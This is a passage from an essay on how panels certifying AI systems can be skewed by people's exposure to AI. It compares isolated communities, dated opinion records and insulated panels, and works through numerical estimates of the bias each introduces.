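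Groups that live apart from AI for years would reveal slower changes, but Dai's point about drift applies to them. An isolated community's opinions will change for reasons of its own, so after a decade it no longer shows what everyone else would have thought without AI. Several separate communities would be better than one. If five drifted in different directions while the connected population moved steadily toward trusting AI, drift would be an unlikely explanation for that trend.

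Dated records are the only comparison that later leakage can't affect, because nobody can influence an answer already on file. They can also help to measure leakage. If a record from before the AI's release shows that 40% of people approved of its kind of conduct, and 55% of the panel and 70% of the exposed group approve now, then λ is again 0.5, provided nothing else has changed people's minds. That assumption may be reasonable over a few months but rarely over ten years, since the panel may have become more favourable simply because it saw AI systems working well.

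### The drawbacks of the most isolated panel

A certifier worried about leakage will want panel members who don't use AI, don't know anyone who does and read little that was written recently. Such people will be unusual. Many will be old or poor, live in remote places or belong to communities that avoid new technology on principle, and some will have heard about AI and decided to avoid it. Mark Twain described a similar problem with juries in *Roughing It* (1872), complaining that a court turned away intelligent and honest men and seated fools when it excluded everyone who had read about a notorious murder.

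Insulated judges will also know less about what they are judging. Someone who has never used an AI assistant may not realise how much users reveal to it, or what can go wrong when it handles a bank account. The certifier can explain these things, but the explanation will come from people who do use AI.

Suppose again that 40% of the whole population would approve of an AI without its influence, and that exposure adds 30 points. Only one person in 20 is isolated, and just 20% of those people approve, because most of them distrust machines in general. A panel of them would have no leakage, but the gap would be 50 points instead of 30. Adjusting for age and income would remove some of the extra 20 points, but not the part that comes from distrust, unless somebody had measured distrust beforehand.

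A panel of ordinary people who have agreed not to use the AI might have a λ of 0.2. Its measured gap would then be 24 points, six points too low, whereas the isolated panel's gap is 20 points too high. The ordinary panel remains more accurate until λ reaches about two thirds.
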